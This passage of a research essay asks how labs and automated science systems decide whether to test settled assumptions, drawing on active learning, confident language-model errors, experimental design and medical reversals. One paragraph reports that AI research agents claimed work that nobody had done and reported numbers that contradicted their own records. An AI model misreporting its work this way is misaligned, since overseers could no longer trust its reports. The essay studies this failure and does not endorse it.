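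The example of filter C shows the trade-off between shared and separate records. Suppose five labs all drop C once its recorded failures outnumber its successes by two. If they take turns trying C and keep one shared record, they have a 44% chance of dropping it when it is better, the same as a single lab. If each lab keeps its own record, the chance that all five drop it is less than 2%. But when C is worse, the labs with a shared record use it about 10 times in total before dropping it, while the labs with separate records use it about 50 times.

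Disagreement can also last too long. Zollman (2010) reported that scientists with extreme initial beliefs keep exploring different methods for longer, which helps when they share all their results. But if they see only some of each other's results, they may never settle on the better method. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that whatever keeps scientists working on different options can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

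Keeping separate records protects the five labs only because each tries C at least once. If they all used the same forecaster and it ranked C too low to try, all five records for C would be empty. Similarly, other labs are likely to run the benchmark test only if their forecasters give the claim a probability lower than 98%, or if someone at the lab is willing to overrule the ranking.

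## What does active learning show about confident errors?

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in active learning, a simpler setting where they can count the mistakes. An active-learning system chooses which data to have labelled or measured next. If it chooses only cases where its predictions are uncertain, it can keep making the same confident mistake no matter how much data it gets.

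### Asking only about uncertain cases

Suppose a lab wants a filter that picks out web pages suitable for training a language model. It has billions of pages, but a person has to read a page to label it suitable or unsuitable. Uncertainty sampling, the most common form of active learning, works like this:

1. People label a few pages chosen at random.
2. The lab trains the filter on all the labels so far.
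3. The filter gives each unlabelled page a probability of being suitable, and a person labels the page nearest to 50%.
4. The lab retrains the filter with the new label and goes back to step 3.

This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose each page has a score, and the suitable pages are exactly those above some unknown cutoff. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* explains that the system can request a label for the middle page, rule out half the possible cutoffs, and repeat. About 20 labels chosen this way locate the cutoff as precisely as a million random ones.

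Step 3 applies the same rule as running the experiments whose results the forecaster can least predict, and it has the same drawback. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a system that looks for cats in photos. A person checks only the photos the system is unsure about, so nobody checks the ones it is certain about.

### A group that nobody labels

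Dasgupta uses four groups of points on a line to show how uncertainty sampling can miss a whole group of cases. Suppose the points are web pages, scored from 0 to 100 by how much they resemble a textbook, and the filter has to use a single cutoff.

| Kind of page | Score | Share of all pages | Suitable? | Wrong with a cutoff of 50 | Wrong with a cutoff of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 0–10 | 45% | No | 0% | 0% |
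| Computer code | 15–20 | 5% | Yes | 5% | 0% |
| Forum posts | 45–55 | 5% | Only above 50 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Textbooks | 90–100 | 45% | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The lab starts by labelling five random pages. There is a 59% chance that all five are adverts or textbooks. If they include some of each, the filter puts its cutoff about halfway between the two, near 50, so its predictions are least certain for forum posts. Every page it then selects for labelling is a forum post.

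The cutoff settles at 50, so the filter rejects all the code, and does so with high confidence because code scores far below 50. A cutoff of 12 would halve the mistakes, but the filter will never reach it, even with unlimited labels. Dasgupta calls the cause sampling bias, meaning that the labelled pages become less and less like the full collection. The benchmark test is in the same position as the code, because the forecaster is too confident of the result to select the test.

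One remedy is to keep every cutoff that fits the labels so far, instead of only the best one. After five labels, most cutoffs between 10 and 90 still fit. These cutoffs classify code differently, so the system gets a label for the first page of code it encounters. Dasgupta describes methods that work this way and provably avoid the trap, and they often need far fewer labels than random sampling.

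This remedy would have the lab test its benchmark. The claim that the benchmark tracks real work and the claim that it no longer does both fit all the scores the lab has collected, but they predict different results when engineers use the models. But almost every scientific claim has some rival that fits the existing data, so a lab that followed this rule would be back to testing almost everything.

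Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, proposed another remedy. Their method sorts the unlabelled cases into groups and subgroups by similarity, then labels random cases from each group, with more from groups whose labels are mixed. A tenth of the pages scoring 20 or less are code, so labelling 20 of them at random would turn up some code 88% of the time.

This method can waste labels too. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two equally large groups, one in which 5% of cases have the minority label and another that is evenly mixed. The method samples the evenly mixed group ten times as often. If the labels in that group are as unpredictable as coin tosses, those extra samples are wasted, and random sampling may do better.

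### Paying people to beat the model

Researchers have also tried looking for confident errors directly. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a company that used a classifier to keep adverts off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contained any. If the classifier caught 95% of the hateful pages, someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one that it had passed as harmless.

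Attenberg and colleagues instead paid online workers to find pages that the classifier got wrong. Their first design gave a fixed bonus for each error, but workers had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether they had found one. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. The final version had separate tasks for finding wrongly flagged pages and missed ones, and it paid more for errors the classifier had made with more confidence, up to 50 cents a page.

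The researchers compared this with the usual check, in which people inspect equal numbers of pages from each range of classifier confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the pages in the usual check. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier had been 100% confident in about a quarter of the errors that workers found, but it had been unsure about most of the errors found by the usual check.

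The percentages somewhat overstate the workers' success. Workers could see how the classifier labeled a page before submitting it, so the figures leave out pages they tried and discarded. More importantly, the errors they found had something in common. A new classifier trained on some of them did well on the rest, which suggests that the original had missed whole kinds of page, not just a few unusual ones.

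### Searching groups of confident predictions

If confident errors tend to occur together, finding one should make others easier to find. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a search method based on this idea. The method needs only a model's predictions and confidence levels, not its training data.

The method takes the cases that the model confidently put in one class, groups those with similar features and similar confidence, and treats the groups as the options in a bandit problem. At each step, it picks a group, gets the true label of a random case in it from a person, and counts a success if the model was wrong. It favours groups that have produced many errors, with a bonus for groups it has rarely tried.

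In one of four trials, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on photos of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. The model learned to go by colour, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. Their search for confident errors soon concentrated on groups of white and brown dogs and checked white cats less, since the model usually got those right. In this trial, the search did better than checking at random or checking the least confident predictions first. The other trials used film reviews, statements of fact or opinion, and product reviews.

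These were favourable conditions. In three of the four trials, the researchers created the errors by removing particular kinds of case from the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. They also counted any prediction above 65% as confident, a threshold far below 98%. They acknowledge that no search will beat blind checking if the available features can't distinguish the errors.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later combined the two methods. It finds simple rules that approximate how a model makes its confident predictions, then uses those rules to set challenges for online workers.

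### Confident errors in language models

Errors in language models also cluster by subject, so known errors can guide a search for more. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia for facts that eight models got wrong. They started with 40 random paragraphs and wrote multiple-choice questions about each. When a model got more than half the questions about a paragraph wrong, they tested similar paragraphs next.

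The models got 38% of the resulting questions wrong on average, compared with 30% of the same number of questions from an earlier automated method. Each error also cost about a ninth as much to find. But Song and colleagues looked for all errors, including those where the model was unsure, so their results don't show how well such a search finds confident errors.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured confident errors directly. They compared five base models, which only predict text, with post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions. They calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the successive pieces of its answer, not from a percentage it stated.

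After post-training, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. Some of the increase came from the models answering with that much confidence more often, whether they were right or wrong. But the share of these confident answers that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% in the base models to 10–26% after post-training. A well-calibrated model would get no more than 5% of them wrong.

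This figure is closer to what the lab needs than average accuracy, but it comes from trivia questions, not experiments. The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two leading models in Kanke's trials were underconfident. Still, a lab with access to the base version of its forecaster could check both versions' near-certain forecasts against known results before choosing one.

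Repeating a question is a poor way to find confident errors. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the post-trained models repeated about 68% of their confident errors when asked the same question ten more times. A common check measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Wrong answers showed more variation than right ones 78% of the time for the base models, but only 51% of the time after post-training, which is about the same as guessing.

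Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. A check based on disagreement between attempts is almost certain to miss these. Such errors were about as common in large models as in small ones, or slightly more common, while errors that varied between attempts were much rarer in large models.

A second model may help catch repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. Kim and colleagues found much more overlap, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the larger Llama model presumably got many of the questions that Qwen missed right. Tan and colleagues also trained a detector on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answers. On science questions, adding this detector raised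 from 73% to 83% the chance of ranking one of Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors as more suspicious than a correct answer.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they can produce the right one. Asking for an important forecast in several wordings may therefore help, although repeating the same wording reveals little.

### When the wrong model chooses the experiments

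Statisticians formalize the lab's problem as optimal experimental design. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, describe its two ingredients as an experiment and a model that simulates its possible results. The method assumes that experiments are costly enough to justify extra calculation, and labs use forecasters for the same reason. But a misspecified model can lead researchers both to choose the wrong experiments and to misinterpret their results.

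Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, tested this with a simple curve. An experiment at setting x, between −4 and 4, gave a result of 1 + 2x − 0.5x² plus a little noise. The model was a straight line.

If the true relationship were a straight line, the most informative experiments would be at the two ends, because distant points determine the slope most precisely. A lab that ran those experiments would measure about −15 at x = −4 and about 1 at x = 4, and fit the line −7 + 2x. At x = 0, this line predicts −7, but the true value is 1. Its squared error averaged over all settings is about 34, six times that of the best possible straight line.

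One measurement in the middle would reveal the mistake, but that experiment ranks last because the model's uncertainty is lowest there. More experiments at the ends wouldn't help, because their results would keep fitting the line.

Tang and colleagues prove a general limit on how large such errors can be. Leaving out some constants, it says that with high probability

average squared error on future cases ≤ C × (B² + K/n − D)

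C measures how unrepresentative the experiments are. It is the largest ratio, across all conditions, of a condition's share of future cases to its share of the experiments. If a condition makes up 20% of future cases but only 2% of the experiments, C is at least 10. B is the largest error made by the best version of the model. K/n shrinks as the number of experiments, n, grows. D is positive when the experiments tend to push the model's predictions against its built-in error, and negative when they tend to reinforce that error.

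If the model is right, B and D are both zero, and enough experiments will reduce the error, no matter how unrepresentative they are. If the model is wrong, B² doesn't shrink however many experiments are run, and unrepresentative experiments can multiply it. The theorem also requires every possible experiment to have some chance of being run. If a lab never runs an experiment like the benchmark test, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

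This is only an upper limit, and Tang and colleagues say they don't know how close real errors come to it, but their simulations broadly agree with it. They let each method choose ten experiments on the curve and repeated this 20 times. When the model allowed for a curve, all the methods ended with similar errors. When it assumed a straight line, choosing experiments only for information did worse than choosing them at random. A rule that rewarded both information and resemblance to future cases did better than both.

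The most representative experiments don't always give the lowest error. In two further simulations, one locating sources of sound and the other timing blood samples after a dose of a drug, the lowest error came from a rule that also tried to counteract the model's built-in error, even though the experiments it chose resembled future cases less than any other method's did. But with some settings, the rule did worse than choosing experiments at random. Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to choose the settings, so a lab that doesn't know how its model is wrong could easily choose badly.

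### How far does the comparison with science go?

The comparison holds for how the mistake survives, because the system never tests its confident predictions. The same thing happens with a filter that has one cutoff and with a straight line through two points, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to language models.

The remedies carry over less well to experiments, partly because labels are much cheaper. A person can label a photo in seconds, and Attenberg and colleagues paid at most 50 cents for an error. Lakkaraju and colleagues let their search check 20% of a model's confident predictions. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 settled assumptions would have to test 200. That would cost about $25,000 at the price of Wang and colleagues' typical experiment, or $240,000 at the price of their reinforcement-learning runs. Giving twenty models to engineers would probably cost more than either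 kind of experiment.

A guided search also needs some errors to guide it. If 2% of the lab's settled assumptions are false and it can run ten tests, there is an 82% chance that it will find no false ones, and so learn little about where to look next. Even if it found one, it might not know which other assumptions were similar. A computer can group white dogs by their color, but a harmful number format and a misleading benchmark have little in common that it could use to group them.

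Experimental results are also harder to interpret than labels. Two people will agree that a photo shows a dog, but most first alarms in the number-format example were false. A search that ran more tests near every alarm would spend much of its budget on false ones. Even when a test does contradict a settled assumption, the error may be in another assumption behind the test, as Duhem pointed out.

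Paying people to look for errors may be the easiest method to adopt. The workers in Beat the Machine could recognize hate speech when they saw it, while nobody can tell at a glance that a benchmark no longer reflects performance on real work. But engineers who use the lab's models every day may have noticed that a higher-scoring model is no more useful than a lower-scoring one. The lab could offer a bonus for proposing a test that proves a near-certain forecast wrong. It would have to run the test before paying, so the test might cost more than the bonus.

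## How do automated science systems choose experiments?

An automated science system proposes experiments, runs them and uses the results to decide what to try next, often without a person approving each step. Its designers therefore have to define "worth running" as a rule a computer can follow. The systems built so far use very different rules, and some would be much more likely than others to choose a test of a settled assumption.

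### Ruling out hypotheses

The first robot scientists studied yeast to work out which enzymes particular genes encode. In each experiment, the robot took a strain with one gene deleted, fed it a chosen set of nutrients and measured how well it grew. To choose the next experiment, it started with a list of possible answers and picked the experiment that minimized the expected cost of narrowing the list to one (Sverchkov and Craven, 2017, *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*).

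Suppose the gene could encode any of four enzymes, all equally likely. Some nutrients restore growth only if the gene encodes one of two particular enzymes, so testing one of these nutrients halves the list of candidates. Two such experiments at £10 each would identify the enzyme for £20. Checking the enzymes one at a time takes 2.25 experiments on average, which would cost £22.50 at £10 per experiment but £18 at £8. A long list of candidates allows too many possible sequences of experiments to compare, so the machine estimated how many more experiments would be needed after each option.

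According to *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), this rule cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The rule did about as well as graduate students in biology and computer science.

That machine still needed some human help. Its fully automated successor, Adam, started up at the end of 2005 (*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*). *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 for which it had no earlier evidence. Adam chose these experiments more simply, by looking for available nutrients within two chemical reactions of the enzyme being studied.

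The cost rule leads the machine to test a settled assumption only if some hypothesis on the list contradicts it. If every hypothesis includes the assumption, they all predict the same result for a test of it, so the test can't shorten the list and the machine never runs it. But if someone adds the opposite of the assumption to the list, even with a probability of 1%, the machine has to rule it out before it can finish. The rule stops only when one hypothesis is left, however unlikely the others are.

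Adam generated its hypotheses from a model of yeast chemistry, so they couldn't cover anything the model left out. The paper's *Supporting Online Material* describes a likely mistake that resulted. Adam concluded that a gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase because deleting the gene changed growth with all 11 nutrients it tried. However, the gene was already known to help control other enzymes, which may explain the same results, and Adam's model included no control mechanisms.

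Adam did check some existing knowledge by accident. Six of its hypotheses already had good evidence in the literature that its database had missed. King and colleagues also reused Adam's growth measurements and found that most of the strains with a deleted gene grew slightly faster than normal yeast. This casts doubt on the common assumption that evolution has tuned normal yeast to grow as fast as possible. Nobody had to prioritize an experiment to test that assumption, because Adam had already recorded the data.

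### Chasing the largest gain

Wang and colleagues' forecaster, which they call a research world model, ranks proposed experiments by their predicted improvement to the current system. They collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings, from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. Those experiments had used 171,862 H100 GPU-hours.

Letting a model choose experiments beats choosing at random. In the setting that used reinforcement learning to improve coding, three random picks from 16 proposals fell short of the best available gain by 4.16 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5's picks fell short by 2.20 points without past records and by 0.83 with 34 of them. In a separate comparison of 13 models, the weakest model, when given records, ranked proposals slightly better than the strongest did without them.

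Wang and colleagues then ran five longer trials, each with eight rounds of three experiments. The best gain the forecaster found was 15.8% higher when it started with 244 records from the same setting than when it started with none. Starting with records from other settings raised the best gain by 11.6%.

A simpler method, averaging the results of the most similar past experiments, can mislead when those experiments used different training recipes. One proposal changed a training algorithm called Muon. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so a program using this method predicted an improvement. But the recipe being tested already used Muon, and the change made the model worse, as Opus 5 had predicted without any past records.

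The benchmark test can't be ranked at all, because each setting fixes how it scores models and a proposal may change only what gets scored. Tests of other assumptions can be ranked, but they are at a disadvantage. Suppose a lab has assumed that a training option makes no difference, and a proposal changes it. The forecaster gives a 98% chance of no effect and a 2% chance of a 10-point gain. It reports the median gain, which is zero, so the proposal ranks below a change that is sure to add 0.1 points, even though the proposal's average gain is twice as large, at 0.2 points.

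Ranking by average gain would correct this, but it would still give no credit for knowledge that helps only later. Wang and colleagues do not solve that problem, though they recommend keeping records of experiments that improved nothing, which would at least preserve what a lab learns from the tests it runs.

### Following surprises

Agarwal and colleagues' AutoDiscovery receives a dataset but no question. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the data, and the system writes and runs a program to test it, then counts a surprise if the result changes the model's mind. Each hypothesis can lead to others, so the tests form a tree, and the system decides which branch to extend by giving each one a score:

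score = s/n + C × √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of tests in the branch, s is how many of them gave surprising results, N is the total number of tests across all branches with the same parent, and C sets how strongly the system favours branches it has tested less.

Suppose C is 1 and two branches have had ten tests each, with three surprises in the first and none in the second. If 30% of tests in the first branch keep producing surprises, the system will run about 15 more tests there before it returns to the second.

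AutoDiscovery rewards surprise only after a test has produced it, and within a branch it picks the next hypothesis at random from those the model has proposed. A test of a near-certain belief therefore has the same chance of being picked as the other proposed tests in its branch. A ranking by expected surprise would put that test near the bottom, because even a perfect test of a well-calibrated 99% belief will contradict it only one time in a hundred.

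This helps most when the model is overconfident. Suppose that in one subject, only 80% of the beliefs it holds with 99% confidence are true. Ten perfect tests of those beliefs have an 89% chance of producing at least one surprise, compared with about 10% in a subject where the model's confidence is justified. Once surprises appear, the search chooses more tests in that subject. Overconfidence therefore makes the search more likely to test a false belief, whereas under the other rules it makes such a test less likely.

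AutoDiscovery requires a larger shift in the model's answers to count a result as a surprise when the original belief was strong, because it pools the answers from before and after the result. Suppose it prompts the model 30 times before the result and 30 times after to judge whether a hypothesis is true. If 18 of the first 30 answers were "true", the result counts as a surprise if at most 12 of the later answers are "true". If all of the first 30 were "true", all 30 later answers must be "false", or the search gets no reward.

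Agarwal and colleagues let AutoDiscovery test 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, mostly from economics, biology and the study of behaviour. It found 5–29% more surprising results than other search methods. Experts in the subjects were also surprised by about two-thirds of these results, so the search wasn't only exposing gaps in the model's knowledge. But each test involved running a program on existing data, which is far cheaper than most experiments. AutoDiscovery could test the lab's benchmark only if the lab had already recorded how useful its models were in real work.

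*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* describes a successor that updates the model's beliefs during the search. For each hypothesis, it first shows the model the 25 most similar earlier results. This eliminated about 37% of the surprises. Rewarding only the remaining surprises barely changed how many the search found. The search improved only when the system also skipped duplicates, preferred hypotheses unlike those it had tested, and dropped any whose probability earlier results had already moved by more than 20 percentage points. With these changes, it found about 31% more surprises that earlier results didn't imply.

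The successor is better at detecting doubts about settled assumptions, since it counts any change of at least 30 percentage points, including a fall from 98% to 60%. But its filter could drop a test just when the test becomes worth running. If an indirect result lowered confidence in the benchmark from 98% to 70%, a 28-point change, the system would treat the question as largely answered and skip the direct test. In the number-format example, a second run is valuable because the first raised an alarm. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* lists a similar limitation, that the method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting under stronger or conflicting evidence.

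### Calculating information gain

A system could instead skip the calculation and ask a language model which experiment would be most informative. A team at Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI for research, compared the two approaches in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. In each case, the system received a biological hypothesis, such as that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. It also received a list of 16 related experiments with their results hidden, and chose which result to reveal first.

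For each experiment, the team's simulator generated one result that supported the tested claim and one that didn't. Ibis0, a small model trained to give well-calibrated probabilities, then estimated how much uncertainty about the main hypothesis would remain after each result.

| How the system chose | Uncertainty removed by the first experiment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Calculated gain, simulated results | 0.155 |
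| Calculated gain, results from past experiments | 0.131 |
| Best model asked directly | 0.062 |
| Random choice | 0.023 |

The best calculated choices yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model's choices. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when the team simply asked it to choose, so good probabilities weren't enough without the calculation. The comparison somewhat favours the calculated choices, because the team measured all information gains by changes in the beliefs of a version of Ibis0. The calculated choices had only a small lead over Claude Opus 5 in how quickly belief moved towards the truth.

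The study can't show how the method handles settled assumptions, because the team chose hypotheses so that half were true and half false. Judging by the figures, though, a test of a strong belief needn't always come last. A perfect test of a 98% belief removes 0.14 bits of uncertainty, more than twice as much as the best prompted model's first choice of experiment did. Most of the 16 experiments bore only indirectly on the hypothesis, so a decisive test would have stood out. The benchmark test in the lab's list is up against more informative tests, since a perfect test of a 50–50 question removes a full bit.

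A forecaster can also revise its predictions by the wrong amount after a new result. Every model the team tested tended to revise too much, though one version of Ibis0 came close to the right amount. A model that overreacts this way will overestimate how informative weak experiments are, and may rank several of them above one decisive test.

### Winning a tournament

Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Nature* in 2026, uses a model's judgement instead of a formula to choose among hypotheses. A scientist gives it a research goal, and language-model agents draft hypotheses. Another agent compares these two at a time, sometimes after a simulated debate, and updates their Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. The agents then refine the leading hypotheses and add the new versions to the ranking.

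The system proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Its explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria matched a result that researchers had reached but not yet published.

A settled assumption would probably do badly in such a tournament, because the judging model considers both how new a hypothesis is and how likely it is to be right. For example, the hypothesis that a benchmark tracks real work isn't new, and the hypothesis that it has stopped doing so sounds wrong. An entry that lost nine comparisons in ten would end up about 380 Elo points below its rivals. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* points out that the co-scientist doesn't use accumulated evidence to update its general picture of the world, so laboratory results wouldn't automatically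 correct the judge.

The scientist can get around this by choosing a different goal, though someone at the lab would first have to think of it. If the goal were to find which of the lab's assumptions about the benchmark is most likely to be wrong, every hypothesis would question the benchmark, and a doubtful-sounding one would no longer compete with promising improvements.

### Trying to prove a hypothesis wrong

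*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes POPPER, a system that starts with a hypothesis supplied by a person. Its agents predict something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true, then look for data that could contradict that prediction. They repeat this with different predictions until the evidence is strong enough or they run out of tests.

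Running many tests gives a false hypothesis many chances to look right by luck. POPPER controls this with e-values, which measure evidence in a form that a system can multiply across tests. One standard way to get an e-value from a p-value is

e = 1 / (2√p)

A small p-value means that data this favourable would be unlikely if the prediction were false. A test with p = 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a second with p = 0.04 gives 2.5, so their product is 12.5. A third with p = 0.64 would give 0.625 and lower the product to 7.8. If the hypothesis is false and each test is valid, the chance that the product ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, no matter how many tests the agents run, so they can accept the hypothesis as soon as it does. On complex biological hypotheses, POPPER did about as well as human scientists in a tenth of the time.

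POPPER starts every hypothesis with a total of 1, however confident anyone is, so the benchmark claim would need as much new evidence as a wild guess. A person would have to submit the claim, though, because POPPER doesn't choose which hypotheses to test. Its guarantee also covers only the mistake of accepting a false hypothesis. If the total for the benchmark claim stayed below 10, the benchmark might be bad, or the data might be too weak to support the claim.

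### Do agents act on what they find?

Running the right test achieves little if the system ignores the result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight areas, including identifying molecules and working out how hidden circuits are wired. They sorted each agent's steps into types, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it or changing a belief, and recorded which steps used the results of other steps.

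In 53% of runs, the agent made a claim without designing a test of it, and in 68% it failed to use at least some of the evidence it gathered. It never updated a belief in 71% of runs, and it revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, all from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the steps.

The choice of software around a model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. Showing an agent the early steps of a successful run didn't improve its performance on the harder problems, which improved only when the agent saw nearly the whole solution.

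Newer agents still have trouble with evidence. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work that nobody had done or reported numbers that contradicted their own records. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have raised its score. The agents often checked their own work leniently and failed to go back when an approach went wrong. Such an agent might run the benchmark test, get a negative result, and still report that the benchmark works.

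Models seem to act consistently on their own probabilities, at least in simple decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in medicine, a game of hidden roles and social science. The models had to give probabilities for some questions and make decisions for others, such as which version of a social science experiment to prioritize in a follow-up. For the most capable models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all their remaining answers combined.

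Consistency means that better probabilities should lead to better choices, but it wouldn't help a lab whose forecaster is wrong. A model that wrongly gives the benchmark 98% would keep neglecting the test. A lab could also state its own threshold, such as running a test whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. The most capable models came close to following thresholds between 5% and 33%. Smolin and Wilder didn't try a threshold below 5%, although the break-even point for the perfect test of the number format was about 2.8%.

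They also found that a model's probability depends partly on the reasoning it happens to produce in a given run. For two weaker models, differences in earlier reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities they gave for the same case. A test near the cutoff could therefore be on the list in one run but not the next.

### Has anyone measured tests of settled assumptions?

None of the evaluations above measures how well a system identifies settled assumptions that are false. The table shows what each one measures and whether exposing a false assumption would raise the system's score.

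| System | What the evaluation counts | Would exposing a false assumption help? |
|---|---|---|
| First robot scientist | Cost of finding the right enzyme | Only if its opposite is on the list |
| Research world models | Largest improvement found | Only if dropping it improves the model |
| AutoDiscovery and its successor | Number of surprises | Yes, as one surprise |
| Information-gain study | Uncertainty removed about a given hypothesis | Only if it is the given hypothesis |
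| Co-scientist | Expert ratings and laboratory results | Only if it fits the scientist's goal |
| POPPER | Correct verdicts on submitted hypotheses | Only if someone submits it |

AutoDiscovery comes closest to rewarding tests of settled assumptions, but it would count the failure of the lab's benchmark as one surprise, the same as an odd correlation that affects nobody's work. TasteVal measures the choice of experiments more directly than any of these systems, but it also rewards only a better score on the task.

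*Into the Unknown* includes at least one project that tests a settled assumption. A plasma physicist asked the agents to find the conditions under which a standard theory stops matching detailed simulations. Because the physicist chose the question, the project tests whether an agent can carry out such a study, but not whether it would have thought of one.

A wider review, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), coded 24 working systems on seven points, including how independent each system is, what its developers released and how it checks that an idea is new. None of the seven covers whether a system ever retests an established claim. A novelty check may even discourage retesting, because a repeat of old work isn't new. Ding and colleagues found published code for 83% of the systems, but found the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a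 run for only 38%. Without those records, outsiders can't easily see which tests a system considered but didn't run.

Researchers could measure how well a system decides when to test settled assumptions by planting one false assumption among many true ones in a simulated lab, then counting how often the system uses part of its budget to look for it. They would also need trials in which every assumption is true. Without them, the highest score would go to a system that tests everything, which no real lab has the resources to do.

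## How often do settled beliefs prove false?

In the number-format example, a perfect test is worth running once the chance that the assumption is false exceeds 2.8%. A lab can't measure that chance for a single assumption, so it has to estimate it from the rate among similar ones. Medicine has the most data, because doctors sometimes run large trials of treatments they already use. Between 13% and 40% of those trials have contradicted established practice, but the rate among all settled assumptions is probably much lower.

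### Medical reversals

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser one. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an existing standard of care, 146 (40%) contradicted it. Another 38% reaffirmed it, according to HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common*, and the rest were inconclusive.

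*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar count from later issues of that journal and from 15 years of *JAMA* and the *Lancet*. Of 1,644 randomized trials of established practices, 396 (24%) were reversals. One tested thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots in the legs of stroke patients. About 10% of patients developed clots with or without the stockings, and those who wore them had more adverse events (5% against 1%).

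The rate is even lower in cancer journals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. Some reversals may also be mistakes, since a trial can miss a real benefit. When Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews of their 396 cases, they found confirmation for 53%, an inconclusive review for 28% and no review for the rest.

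### The drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, assuming this would prevent deaths.

Starting in 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the assumption that suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would prevent deaths. Its organizers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then assigned 1,498 of these patients to keep taking it or to take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The organizers had originally planned to test only for a benefit.

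A forecaster trained on the medical literature of 1986 would probably have predicted that the drugs would reduce deaths. That literature included many papers showing that extra beats predict death and that the drugs suppress them, but no large trial that counted deaths. It also lacked a small British trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in 1980. Nine patients on lorcainide died and only one on placebo, but the researchers put this down to chance and didn't publish the result until 1993.

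CAST was expensive, but the expense was small compared with what was at stake, because so many patients were already taking the drugs. The lab's benchmark test is similar. Doctors used extra heartbeats as a stand-in for the risk of death, as the lab uses benchmark scores for usefulness, and in both cases everyday work produces plenty of data, but only about the stand-in.

### Doctors test what they doubt

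Trials of established practices are expensive, so people usually test a practice only when they have some reason to doubt it. If those doubts have even a little merit, mistaken practices will be more common among those tested than among the rest.

Suppose doctors rely on 1,000 practices, of which 50 (5%) don't work. They come to doubt 60% of the ones that don't work and 10% of the ones that do. If they test every practice they doubt, they run 125 trials, 30 of them on practices that don't work. The reversal rate is 24%, the same as Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, although only 5% of all the practices don't work.

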